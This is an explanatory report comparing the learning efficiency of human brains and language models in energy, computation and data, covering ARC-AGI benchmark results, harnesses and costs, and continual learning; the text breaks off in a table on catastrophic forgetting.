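The best-known estimate of training energy is for GPT-3, which OpenAI trained in 2020. *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* (Bahi, Ourici and Gasmi, 2026) puts it at about 1,287 MWh, as much as 370 brains use in 20 years. BLOOM, an open model of almost the same size, took 433 MWh on newer chips. The GPT-3 figure comes from *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021), which multiplies the number of chips by the hours they ran, their average power and an allowance for the building's own energy use. *Carbontracker* (2020) estimates only 189 MWh for GPT-3 because it assumes that the chips worked at top speed throughout, when in practice chips are idle for much of a training run until data arrives.

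Developers of open models have since published better numbers. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) measured the power used by the chips that trained Olmo 3, a family of models with 7 and 32 billion weights from the Allen Institute for AI, and added the power used by the rest of the data centre. Pre-training the larger model took 1,423 MWh, all the final runs together took 1,947 MWh, and the whole project took about 12,300 MWh, or 12.3 gigawatt-hours (GWh). Most of the energy beyond the final runs went on trial runs, failed runs and tests of different settings. These accounted for 82 per cent of the chip time, even without counting the generation of artificial training text.

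After the shared training stages, the 32-billion-weight reasoning version needed another 98 MWh, 17 times as much as the ordinary version needed. Most of this energy went into generating practice answers that averaged more than 10,000 tokens each.

The largest estimate of training energy is for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that training it used 310 GWh. Epoch multiplied 246 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H100 by three quarters of the chip's maximum power, then by about 2.4 to account for other equipment and cooling. It warns that the number of chip-hours is based largely on vague public statements by xAI.

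| Training | Energy | Brains for 20 years | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 2020 | 1.3 GWh | 370 | Chip hours and average power |
| Olmo 3, final runs | 1.9 GWh | 560 | Measured chip power, estimated overhead |
| Apertus 1.0 | about 5 GWh | 1,400 | Chip hours and assumed power |
| Olmo 3, whole project | 12.3 GWh | 3,500 | Mostly measured chip power, estimated overhead |
| Grok 4, 2025 | 310 GWh | 88,000 | Estimate from company statements |

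The developers of the leading closed models of 2026 publish no such figure. The French company Mistral has disclosed more than most. It reported emissions equal to 20,400 tonnes of carbon dioxide for training and 18 months of use. *Expert Assessment* (2025) points out that it did not report the energy used. Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, still considers Mistral's report the best data available from a major developer.

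Some comparisons with the brain exaggerate the gap. Popescu-Belis describes the brain's energy use as a million times smaller, even after allowing for the different lengths of training. But one gigawatt-hour is roughly a million times what a brain uses in a day or two. It is only about 285 times what a brain uses in 20 years, and even the estimate for training Grok 4 is less than 100,000 times that 20-year total.

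A comparison in *More than MACs* now errs in the other direction, by understating the energy used in training. Olin-Ammentorp equates the energy needed to train a model with 10 billion weights with what a human body uses in 25 years, which is 22 MWh at 100 watts. Training the base model for the smaller Olmo 3 took 315 MWh, although it has only 7 billion weights. Developers now train small models on much more text than they once did, because this improves the models while keeping them cheap to run.

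Training energy also depends heavily on equipment. Patterson and colleagues describe an early translation transformer that took 316 kilowatt-hours to train on ordinary chips in an average American data centre, but 40 on Google's own chips in Iowa. A brain uses 40 kilowatt-hours in 12 weeks.

### How much computation the brain performs

Nobody knows how many operations the brain performs, so we can't tell how much of the energy gap comes from equipment. The usual starting point is *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Carlsmith asks how many floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic on real numbers, a computer would have to perform each second to do any task a brain can do.

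Carlsmith's main method counts the spikes that arrive at synapses, as Olin-Ammentorp did for operations per joule, but uses wider ranges. He assumes each neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times per second, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ arriving spikes per second, and allows 1 to 100 operations for each spike, for a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. Computing when each of the 10¹¹ neurons fires takes a similar total, at 100 to a million FLOP per second per neuron. He expects learning to fit within the same range, and he leaves out hormones and other slow or imprecise signals because he thinks they would add little.

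A factor of 100 in this ten-thousandfold range comes from uncertainty about the number of synapses and how often neurons fire, and another factor of 100 comes from uncertainty about how much detail a computer would have to model. Neuroscientists cannot reliably measure how a neuron turns its inputs into an output while an animal is behaving normally. One group needed a deep artificial network to reproduce a single neuron's behaviour, and at that level of detail the whole brain might require 10²¹ FLOP per second. But many neurons may carry nearly the same signal, in which case a computer would not have to model each one.

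Carlsmith's other methods narrow the range very little. One estimates the computation needed to imitate part of the brain and scales it up to the whole. The robotics researcher Hans Moravec estimated that the retina's work takes 10⁹ calculations per second, which implies 10¹² to 10¹⁵ for the whole brain. But Moravec assumed that the retina only detects edges and motion, and newer models of its cells imply 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ for the whole brain. Physics gives a looser upper bound, since an ideal computer running on 20 watts could perform at most about 7 × 10²¹ ordinary FLOP per second.

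Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not enough to match the human brain, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10 per cent chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. He is estimating how much computation would be enough, so the minimum could be far lower. He compares the problem to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows that this number of bricks can span the river but not whether fewer could.

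A brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would perform about 6 × 10²³ operations in 20 years. GPT-3's training took 3.14 × 10²³, about half as many. Epoch AI estimates 2.1 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, a figure it marks as imprecise. The estimate for Grok 4, the largest training run known to Epoch AI, is about 5 × 10²⁶.

| Assumed brain rate (FLOP per second) | Brain total over 20 years (FLOP) | GPT-4 compared with the brain | Grok 4 compared with the brain |
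|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 6 × 10²¹ | 3,300 times as much | 79,000 times as much |
| 10¹⁵ | 6 × 10²³ | 33 times as much | 790 times as much |
| 10¹⁷ | 6 × 10²⁵ | a third as much | 8 times as much |

Grok 4's training therefore took more computation than a human upbringing, even at the top of Carlsmith's main range, while GPT-4's may have taken less. If the brain needed 10²¹ FLOP per second, no model's training would have come within a factor of a thousand of the computation in a human upbringing.

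We can use the energy and computation estimates to work out roughly how much of the energy gap better hardware could close. Grok 4's training used 88,000 times as much energy as a brain uses in 20 years. If the brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the training run performed 790 times as many operations and used about 110 times as much energy on each. Better chips could remove the factor of 110, but only a better way of learning could remove the factor of 790. If the brain instead performs 10¹³ FLOP per second, almost the whole gap comes from the number of operations, while at 10¹⁷ almost all of it comes from the hardware. So we can't conclude from the energy gap alone that language models learn wastefully, although the gap in data suggests that they do.

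### Words heard and words read

Popescu-Belis estimates that young children hear at most a few thousand words a day. The organisers of BabyLM, a research competition for models trained on small amounts of text, use a range of 2 to 7 million words a year, or less than 100 million by the age of 13. LeCun says a typical language model is trained on 20 trillion tokens, which is about 10 trillion words at two tokens per word. That is at least 100,000 times as many words as a child hears by 13. Reading them all at 200 words a minute, without stopping, would take 95,000 years.

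The models therefore have much lower sample efficiency, meaning that they need more data to reach a given level of skill. The ratio overstates the difference, though, because models learn much more than one language from the 10 trillion words. The text covers dozens of languages, medicine, law and programming, far more than any 13-year-old knows. To find out how much text a network needs to learn language alone, researchers have to train one on about as many words as a child encounters.

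The BabyLM competition has run every year since 2023. Entrants may train a model on either 10 million or 100 million words, and the organisers' own collection includes speech to children, other conversations, subtitles and children's books. One of the main tests of grammar uses pairs of sentences such as "the keys to the cabinet are lost" and "the keys to the cabinet is lost". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability.

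The winner of the 2024 round, GPT-BERT, learned to predict the next word and to fill in missing words. After training on 100 million words, it chose the correct sentence in about 86 per cent of the grammar pairs, slightly less often than individual people choose the intended answer. It did much worse on a test of basic knowledge about objects, space and social life, scoring under 60 per cent where guessing would give 50. The organisers found that entries using more computation generally did better. Some models had gone through the same text hundreds of times, whereas a child hears most sentences once, though sleep may replay some of the day's experience.

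For the 2025 round, the organisers limited models to ten passes through the text. Some entries trained on 100 million words still beat the best methods of earlier years, and scores were less closely correlated with computation than before. The most successful entries changed the network's design or its training objective. By contrast, training a model on simple text before difficult text, as one might teach a child, had brought little benefit in the first round.

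These results weaken the claim that a neural network needs trillions of words to learn grammar, but they do not show that it can learn everything a child learns from the same number of words. None of these small models can hold a conversation as a 12-year-old does. Their task is also easier in one respect, because written text is already divided into words, while an infant has to find the words in a stream of sound. For knowledge of the world, the gap in sample efficiency remains very large, and LeCun has proposed an explanation for it.

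### LeCun's count of visual data

LeCun argues that a four-year-old has taken in about twice as much data through the eyes as a language model takes in from its training text. By that age, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours. The two optic nerves have about 2 million fibres between them, and he assumes that each carries about one byte per second. That makes 2 megabytes per second, or about 115 terabytes over 16,000 hours. A language model trained on 20 trillion tokens, at three bytes per token, takes in 60 terabytes. LeCun infers that text alone will never produce human-level intelligence.

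LeCun's count measures the data that enters a child's brain, which may be very different from what the child learns. Most of what a person sees at one moment is the same as a moment earlier. Olin-Ammentorp cites research that found people process only about ten bits per second in tasks such as talking, playing video games and solving a Rubik's cube. At that rate, 16,000 hours would come to 72 megabytes, less than a millionth of LeCun's total. Neither number measures learning, and they differ so much that a count of bytes is weak evidence of how much a child learns.

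Blind children offer a better test of whether the missing 115 terabytes explain why children need so few words. Children born blind learn language without needing vastly more words than sighted children, which counts against that explanation. *Language and Experience* (1985), by the psychologists Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman, describes how blind children acquired language much as sighted children do, including words for seeing. When Landau and Gleitman told a blind three-year-old to "look up", she raised her hands, whereas sighted children wearing blindfolds tilted their heads back. She had worked out from how people around her used "look" that, for her, it meant exploring with the hands.

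Sight helps children learn words early on. Campbell, Casillas and Bergelson (2024) compared the vocabularies of 40 blind children, most of them toddlers, with those of several thousand sighted children. The blind children were about half a year behind on average, with wide variation, but their vocabularies contained much the same kinds of words. This delay is tiny compared with the 100,000-to-one gap in the amount of text between language models and children.

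Vision therefore cannot be the main reason why children learn language from so few words. This does not refute LeCun's wider claim that text is a poor source of knowledge about the physical world, because blind children also learn from touch, sound, their own movements and other people's responses. But these sources provide much less data than the eyes. If they are enough for a child to understand the physical world, the benefit must come from the kind of experience rather than the amount of data.

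Adding pictures to a language model's training has not so far made it learn as efficiently as a child. BabyLM's 2024 round had a track for models that learned from text and images together, and no entry beat the organisers' baseline models. The images were captioned pictures, so the result is little evidence about systems that can move around and handle objects.

### Evolution as earlier training

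A language model's weights start out random, whereas evolution has shaped the newborn's brain over hundreds of millions of years. Olin-Ammentorp describes evolution as the slowest way people learn, and Altman also counted it when he defended AI's energy use. On this view, comparing a whole training run with one childhood is unfair, because much of the brain's training happened through evolution, before birth.

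The size of the genome limits how much evolution can pass on. It has about 3 billion letters, each worth two bits, for a total of 750 megabytes, and only some of it concerns the brain. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that a brain's synapses store at least 59 terabytes, almost 80,000 times as much as the whole genome. Genes therefore cannot set the strength of each connection individually. They can determine which regions connect, how synapses change with experience, and what a baby pays attention to.

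That makes evolution more like the choice of a network's design and training method than like pre-training itself. Its closest counterpart is the experiments developers run before the final training run, which is itself the closest counterpart to a childhood. These experiments took up most of the chip time in the Olmo 3 project. According to Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, final runs made up only 9.6 per cent of R&D compute spending at OpenAI and 22.6 per cent at MiniMax, a Chinese developer.

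People used the energy of human evolution to stay alive, and hardly any of it went into improving the brain's ability to learn. Including it in the human total can therefore make the brain look arbitrarily wasteful. About 100 billion people have ever lived. If each had used 100 watts for 20 years, the total would be 1.75 billion GWh, more than 5 million times the estimate for Grok 4.

Language models also benefit from human evolution, because people wrote most of their training text. At 60 joules of brain energy per word of finished prose, writing 10 trillion words would take about 170 GWh, more than half the estimate for Grok 4's training. This figure is rough because training sets contain copies and machine-written text, but a full account of how humans or language models learn includes a great deal of work done by others.

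Evolution is still a good reason not to infer from the 100,000-fold gap in words that neural networks learn badly by nature. A better starting point might close much of the gap, and evolution has produced one. But nobody can yet describe that starting point in enough detail for an engineer to copy it. Inherited knowledge also cannot explain everything that people learn quickly. Writing is only about 5,000 years old and algebra is younger, so no one inherits either, yet students learn both from an amount of instruction that would be negligible in a training set.

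### Sharing one model among many users

A company can train a model once and copy its weights to as many machines as it likes, whereas each person has to learn algebra separately. According to Ostrovsky, roughly a billion people used ChatGPT each week in June 2026. If the energy for a training run as large as Grok 4's were divided among that many people, each person's share would be 310 watt-hours, which a brain uses in 15 and a half hours. If the experiments beforehand used nine times as much energy as the training run, including them would raise the share to six and a half days of brain energy, still a tiny fraction of what a brain uses during a 20-year education.

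Developers can also save energy by training a new model from a copy of an existing model's weights. According to *Apertus 1.5* (2026), pre-training the first version of Apertus, an open Swiss model, took roughly 5 GWh. The developers started version 1.5 from existing weights, and its main training runs took about 1.1 GWh. People pass on what they know by teaching, which is much slower than copying weights.

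For a society deciding whether to train a model, the training energy per user matters more than the total. If a model does the work of at least 88,000 people, a 310 GWh training run uses less energy than their brains used while they grew up, leaving aside the energy needed to run the model. A single model could plausibly do that much work.

But sharing a model divides the resources used to train it among more people without making the learning more efficient. The model has to read the same number of words whether it has one user or a billion. Sharing also helps least with knowledge that only a few people need, such as how a particular family business keeps its accounts. A new employee learns that in a few weeks, during which their brain uses about 3 kilowatt-hours per week for everything it does.

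## Intelligence defined as efficiency in learning new skills

A system that needs more energy or more text than a person to reach the same result is more expensive. Whether it is also less intelligent depends on how intelligence is defined. If intelligence is the ability to do things, inefficiency doesn't reduce it. But one influential definition equates intelligence with efficiency in learning new skills, and its supporters have built a series of tests that compare people with machines.

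### Chollet's definition

François Chollet, then a software engineer at Google, defined intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) as the efficiency with which a system turns its existing knowledge and its experience into skill at unfamiliar tasks. He wanted to separate intelligence from skill because programmers can produce high skill at almost any single task by giving a system enough built-in knowledge or practice. A chess program that beats every grandmaster, for example, may be unable to play draughts.

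In simplified form, his formula is

intelligence = average over tasks of w × D ÷ (P + E)

The average covers a chosen set of tasks, each with a skill level the system has to reach, and w is each task's importance. P is priors, the share of the solution that the system has before it starts. E is experience, the relevant new information it takes in while practising. D is generalisation difficulty, the share of the solution that practice does not supply. It is near zero if the test repeats the practice examples and near one if the test is very different.

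Suppose two people learn a card game well enough to win under changed rules. One already knew a similar game and played 1,000 hands, while the other had never played cards before and played ten. They play equally well, but the second person has a much smaller P + E and so counts as more intelligent. Chollet measures these quantities by the length of the shortest computer program that solves a task. No general method can find that length, so nobody can calculate the formula for a real person or language model, and tests can only approximate it.

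Other definitions depend only on what a system can do. OpenAI, for example, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) by whether a system outperforms people at most economically valuable work. An employer may reasonably prefer that definition, because employers care about the quality of the work, not how the worker learned to do it. Chollet's definition is more useful for predicting how a system will handle a job nobody prepared it for. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in the form of a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that this is all people ordinarily mean by the word. A surgeon of 65 may learn new software more slowly than a teenager, and few people would call her less intelligent for that reason alone.

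The formula has no term for energy, computation or money. A learner running on a megawatt gets the same score as one running on 20 watts if both start with the same knowledge and need the same practice. Chollet's definition therefore does not support the argument from energy use. It does support the argument from data, since a learner that needs 100,000 times as many words as a child has a far larger E, although the child's inherited abilities add to P.

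### The grid puzzles

Chollet published a set of puzzles with his paper, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, in which a hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles assume only knowledge that people acquire very early, such as that objects persist and that shapes can be symmetrical. In this small example, made up for illustration, 0 is an empty cell and each other digit is a colour:

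```
First example       Second example      Test

0 3 0     0 0 0     0 2 0     0 0 0     6 0 0     ? ? ?
0 0 0  →  0 0 0     0 0 0  →  0 2 0     0 0 8  →  ? ? ?
0 0 5     0 3 5     0 4 0     0 4 0     6 0 1     ? ? ?
```

In the first example, the 3 moves down two rows and the 5 stays where it is. This fits both "move down two rows if there is room" and "go to the bottom row". The second example rules out both, because the 2 moves down only one row and stops on top of the 4. The simplest remaining rule is that coloured cells fall until something stops them. In the test grid, the upper 6 falls one row and lands on the other 6, while the 8 already rests on the 1. The answer, from the top row to the bottom, is 0 0 0, then 6 0 8, then 6 0 1, and every cell has to be right.

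Real puzzles have grids of up to 30 by 30 cells and ten colours. People take about 30 seconds on average to solve one, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet set up with the entrepreneur Mike Knoop. In March 2025 the foundation released a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, whose puzzles combine several rules and take people about 300 seconds.

### Games without instructions

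ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small computer games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The player gets no instructions and has to find out by trying what the keys do and how to win. Each game has several levels that build on what the earlier ones taught.

The score depends on how many actions a player needs. On each level, it is

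(h ÷ a)²

where a is the number of actions the AI system took and h is the number a typical successful person took on a first attempt. A system that takes 20 actions where the person took 10 gets 25 per cent, and one that takes 100 gets 1 per cent. Later levels count for more, and a cap stops a lucky shortcut from raising the average much. This comes closer to Chollet's formula than the earlier tests did, because every action is a piece of experience. Computation between actions is free, so a model can think about each move for as long as its operator will pay for.

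The foundation reports that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games, but it kept only games in which at least two of the ten members of the public who tried them finished every level. The baseline h also comes only from people who completed the level. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders estimate from the foundation's game records that the average human tester scored 48 per cent. OpenAI has an interest in a low figure, but the true average must be well below 100 per cent because people who gave up scored nothing for the remaining levels.

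### Scores and costs

Language models did very badly on the puzzles for years. GPT-3 scored zero on ARC-AGI-1 in 2020, and GPT-4o scored 5 per cent in 2024. In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7 per cent at $26 per puzzle, and 87.5 per cent with 172 times as much computation. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) now puts the cost of the second run at $4,560 per puzzle, compared with about $5 for a person.

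ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 88.0 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 in 2026, at 67 cents per puzzle. That was slightly higher than the score from o3's more expensive run, and about 6,800 times cheaper. On ARC-AGI-3, however, the same model scored only 1.5 per cent, at a cost of more than $10,000.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose quickly after its launch in March 2026, when the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8 per cent in early July, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 per cent two weeks later, and GPT-6 Astra passed 60 per cent in September.

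| Test | System | Score | Cost per puzzle or game |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | o3 preview, December 2024 | 75.7% | $26 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | o3 preview, 172 times the computation | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Claude Opus 4.8, 2026 | 88.0% | $0.67 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Best competition entry, 2025 | 24% | $0.20 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Claude Opus 4.8, 2026 | 72.1% | $2.74 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Opus 4.8, 2026 | 1.5% | over $180 |
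| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness, September 2026 | 62.7% | $475 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness, September 2026 | 99.9% | $342 |

The costs per game for ARC-AGI-3 are ARC Prize's totals divided by the 55 games in the set it uses for commercial models. People received about $13 for each game they attempted, so Astra's better run cost about 27 times as much per game. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize also prices the brain's energy as electricity, at 0.067 cents per game, and considers this the closer comparison. But a commercial model's price also covers chips, staff and profit, so a person's pay is the better comparison.

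As of 20 November 2026, ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 at 100 per cent, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7, without giving costs. The same list uses the more favourable of Astra's two runs for GPT-6, so the newer scores may not be comparable with the 62.7 per cent. Other recent models scored much lower, including Grok 4.7 with 10 per cent in September and a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with 6 per cent in October.

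### Why Astra got two scores

A language model needs a program called a harness to play a game. The harness gives the model each new frame, passes the model's action to the game and determines how much of the past the model receives on the next turn. ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses that preserve different information from earlier turns.

With the Standard harness, Astra could keep notes it wrote, but it lost its private reasoning after every turn. The Provider Adapter harness keeps that reasoning between turns and replaces the older part of the record with a summary when the record grows too long (compaction). Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter harness.

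OpenAI had found the same problem with an earlier model in July. Bigio and Sanders noticed that GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out each game afresh on every turn and no longer had access to its oldest moves. When they kept its reasoning between turns and turned on compaction, its score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it produced a sixth as many tokens. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that its standard setup leaves out company-specific settings so that comparisons between models are fair. Since September, ARC Prize has reported scores both with and without these settings.

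The Standard harness is better for ranking models from different companies, but the Provider Adapter is fairer for comparing models with people, because a person playing a game remembers what she was thinking a moment ago. A harness can also give a model too much help. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes a harness, developed on three of the public games, that raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from zero to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game but left it at zero on another. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that has a model write each game's rules as a program and test the program against what happens. The paper reports a score of about 99 per cent on the public games, which ARC Prize has not verified. Part of the credit for such a score belongs to the people who designed the method. That objection hardly applies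 to Astra, because the Provider Adapter contains no strategy for the games.

ARC Prize concludes that Astra has passed the human level on its measure of efficiency. With the Provider Adapter, the model needed fewer actions than the typical successful person on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. It recorded objects, rules and plans in a compact notation it invented as it played. The test's designers say they had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than machines even after machines could finish the games. They call the result meaningful progress towards generalisation but do not claim that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals, which the real world often lacks.

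It is also unclear how unfamiliar the games were. ARC-AGI-3 counts experience from the first move, whereas E in Chollet's formula includes any earlier practice that helps with the task. If a company trains a model on thousands of similar games, the model may learn a new one in few actions and still be an inefficient learner overall. The private games are deliberately different from the public ones, which reduces this problem but does not remove it. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes a check with Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Claude Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 far less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3, and it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in an unusual way. Ning thinks this is consistent with training on similar games. Greg Kamradt, one of the researchers behind ARC-AGI-3, replied that the results do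 not rule out a broader gain in reasoning. Nobody has reported the same check for Astra. People also come to the games with earlier practice, often years of it.

### Buying a score with computation

In its costlier run, o3 generated 57 million tokens per puzzle, while a person solves one in half a minute. To many critics, this looks like opening a combination lock by trying every number, which requires no understanding of locks. On this view, a score that depends on so much computation reflects the budget rather than the system's intelligence.

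The lock is a poor comparison, however, because it opens when the number is right, whereas a solver of the grid puzzles normally gets two attempts and no hints. Even a grid of 3 by 3 cells in ten colours can be filled in a billion ways, so a system that generates thousands of candidates still has to recognise the right one. In ARC-AGI-3, blind trial and error uses up actions and lowers the score towards zero. Chollet himself denied that o3's result was just brute force. He pointed out that no amount of extra computation would have raised GPT-4 to such scores, and he attributed the gain to a new ability to recombine existing knowledge when solving a new puzzle.

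The fall in price is another reason to doubt that high spending explains the scores. If o3 had needed $4,560 per puzzle because machines can only solve such problems by massive search, a later model could not have done as well for 67 cents. Astra's results also suggest that its high score did not come from spending more. With the Standard harness, its most expensive run cost $49,791 and scored 35.2 per cent, while its cheapest cost $26,098 and scored 62.7 per cent. Preserving the reasoning raised the score to 99.9 per cent and lowered the cost again.

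Still, part of the fall in price may come from familiarity. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper argues that the newest models have seen so many puzzles like those in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 that they need to adapt less during the test. While working on a puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which is the test's colour code, although the prompt had not mentioned it. Such practice moves some of the cost from the test to training and lowers the generalisation difficulty. The drop from $4,560 to 67 cents is therefore good evidence that a score does not require massive computation when the model is used, but weaker evidence that models have become more intelligent in Chollet's sense.

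Using little computation does not prove intelligence either. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a network with only 75 million weights that solved about 76 per cent of the public puzzles in ARC-AGI-1. Training it from scratch and producing the answers took a little over four hours on one chip. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a program that searches for short rules that explain a puzzle, without a neural network. It solved 13 per cent of the public puzzles in ARC-AGI-2 for less than a hundredth of a cent each. In both cases, people who knew the puzzles designed the system around them. That built-in knowledge counts as a large P in Chollet's formula, and the amount of computation does not reflect it.

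ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* nevertheless plots scores against cost and describes true intelligence as solving problems efficiently "with minimal resources". This goes well beyond the 2019 definition. Doubling the price of electricity would make every model less efficient by this standard without making any of them less intelligent.

### From "costs more" to "cannot"

A system that solves a problem at great expense can still solve it, so high cost implies inability only if spending is capped. ARC Prize caps spending in its competitions, where entrants have had $50 of computing for 120 puzzles, according to its *Leaderboard*. Under that cap, the costlier version of o3 could not have finished one puzzle, and Claude Opus 4.8, at 67 cents per puzzle, would have run out of money after 74. With a larger budget, both models could finish the set unchanged.

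Some limits are physical. A robot that runs on a small battery cannot use a model that needs a rack of chips, unless it has a radio link to a data centre. A car has to brake within a fraction of a second, even if its computer could produce a better answer in a minute. Power supply also limits the number of users. If a prompt to a coding agent takes 150 watt-hours, a data centre with 946 megawatts can handle about 6.3 million such prompts an hour, which is too few to give every office worker in the world a constant assistant. This kind of shortage restricts how many people can use the model at once without changing what it can do for each of them. A shortage does limit ability if it stops companies from training larger models.

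How fast a machine's costs rise with the difficulty of a task matters more than how high they are. If a machine costs 27 times as much as a person on every task, it can still do everything the person can, and falling prices may make it competitive. But if a method's cost doubles with each extra step in a problem, a problem with 100 more steps costs about 10³⁰ times as much, so the method can't solve it in practice, whatever the budget or power supply. The two o3 runs showed steep growth, since 172 times the computation added only 12 percentage points. The cheaper and better models that followed suggest that the steep growth came from o3's method rather than from language models in general. To settle this, researchers would have to measure how one model's cost rises as problems get steadily longer.

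Learning inefficiently from examples is more likely to make a skill impossible to learn than using energy inefficiently, because developers can buy more electricity but often cannot get more examples at any price. If only 40 people in the world have a certain disease, a system that needs 10,000 cases cannot learn to diagnose it. A model can manage with the 40 if its training on other diseases has taught it enough, just as earlier training lets it learn the rule of a grid puzzle from three examples. Where examples are scarce and earlier training does not help, a system that learns inefficiently cannot acquire the skill.

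## Continual learning and why fixed weights may matter

GPT-6 Astra learned to play dozens of unfamiliar games without changing its weights, so deleting its notes and reasoning would have erased what it had learned. Playing the same games changes a person a little, and some of that change lasts. Many critics of language models think an agent without such lasting change starts every job with no experience from earlier ones.

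### What continual learning is

Continual learning means gaining knowledge and skill from a stream of experience without losing what was learned earlier. Suppose a learner meets tasks one after another, and let s(i, t) be its score on task i just after it has learned task t. A continual learner keeps s(t, t) high however large t becomes, so it can still learn its thousandth task. It also keeps s(i, t) close to s(i, i), so learning the thousandth task does not make it forget the tenth. It does this without going back over all its past experience each time, which excludes a system that stores everything and retrains from scratch every night.

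Some researchers set a higher standard for continual learning. In *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, the AI researcher Andrew Lampinen defines it as the ability to keep improving throughout a system's existence, and he wants earlier learning to make later learning faster. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on the subject, told Transformer that human-level learning would also require a system to collect its own training data from new experiences and work out what problem it is trying to solve.

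Developers and users already have several ways to adapt a finished model, and people often call all of them learning.

| Method | What lasts | Where it lasts | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-context learning | Nothing, once the text leaves the window | Nowhere | Computation and memory for every token in the window |
| Retrieval from stored notes | The notes | Files outside the model | Finding the right note and reading it again each time |
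| Fine-tuning | A change in knowledge, skill or style | The weights, or a small set of added weights | Prepared examples, a training run and a risk of forgetting |
| Periodic retraining | Whatever developers put into the new training data | The weights of the next version | A large training run and a long wait |
| Continual learning in the weights | What the system learned from its own experience | Weights that change in use | Extra computation in use, and perhaps separate weights for each user |

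Erik Hoel argues in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* that in-context learning only mimics learning, using an external memory. If the same model receives the same text a year later, it computes the same probabilities, whereas hearing a question once slightly changes a person. This argument depends on what counts as part of the system. During a conversation, the server stores the keys and values that attention has computed from the text. If these are included, the system's internal state changes with every word, but the changes are lost when the server discards the keys and values.

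Chatbots with a memory feature keep stored notes between conversations by summarising past ones and loading the summary into the context window when the next conversation begins. The online forum post *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes similar files that a coding agent reads at the start of each session. Notes take up almost no storage, but they help only when the right one is in the context window.

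Fine-tuning is further training on chosen examples. A popular, less demanding version, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the original weights frozen and trains a small set of added ones. According to Transformer, one such set needs only as much memory as a short phone video, but the method cannot handle large changes in skill. Developers can also update a model by starting from existing weights, as the developers of Apertus did, so Transformer overstates the work involved when it says they have to retrain a model on everything it already learned as well as the new material. Even so, something an office has just learned reaches the weights only when the next version comes out, and only if the developers include it.

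Keeping separately updated weights for each user would be expensive. A copy of a model with 32 billion weights takes up 32 gigabytes at 8 bits per weight, while a page of notes takes up a few kilobytes. Separate copies would also lose most of the savings from batching. The forum post therefore predicts that the first uses will involve many people sharing the same updates, such as the staff of one company.

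Fixed weights also have a safety advantage. Transformer points out that malicious users could easily corrupt a model that learned from everything they told it. The computer scientist Yejin Choi warned at Davos in early 2026 that safety test results might no longer apply to a model that kept learning after its release.

### Catastrophic forgetting

The simplest way to build a continual learner is to keep updating the model's weights with each new experience. Catastrophic forgetting is the main reason this works badly, and a model with only two weights is enough to show it.

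The model's output is w1·x1 + w2·x2, and both weights start at 0. Task A has the input (1, 1) and the target 2. The output is too low and the two inputs are equal, so training raises both weights by the same amount until they reach (1, 1). Task B has the input (1, 0) and the target 0. The model now outputs 1, which is too high, and only w1 affects the output because x2 is 0. Training therefore lowers w1 to 0 and leaves w2 unchanged, so the weights end at (0, 1).

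| Stage | Weights | Output on A (target 2) | Output on B (target 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
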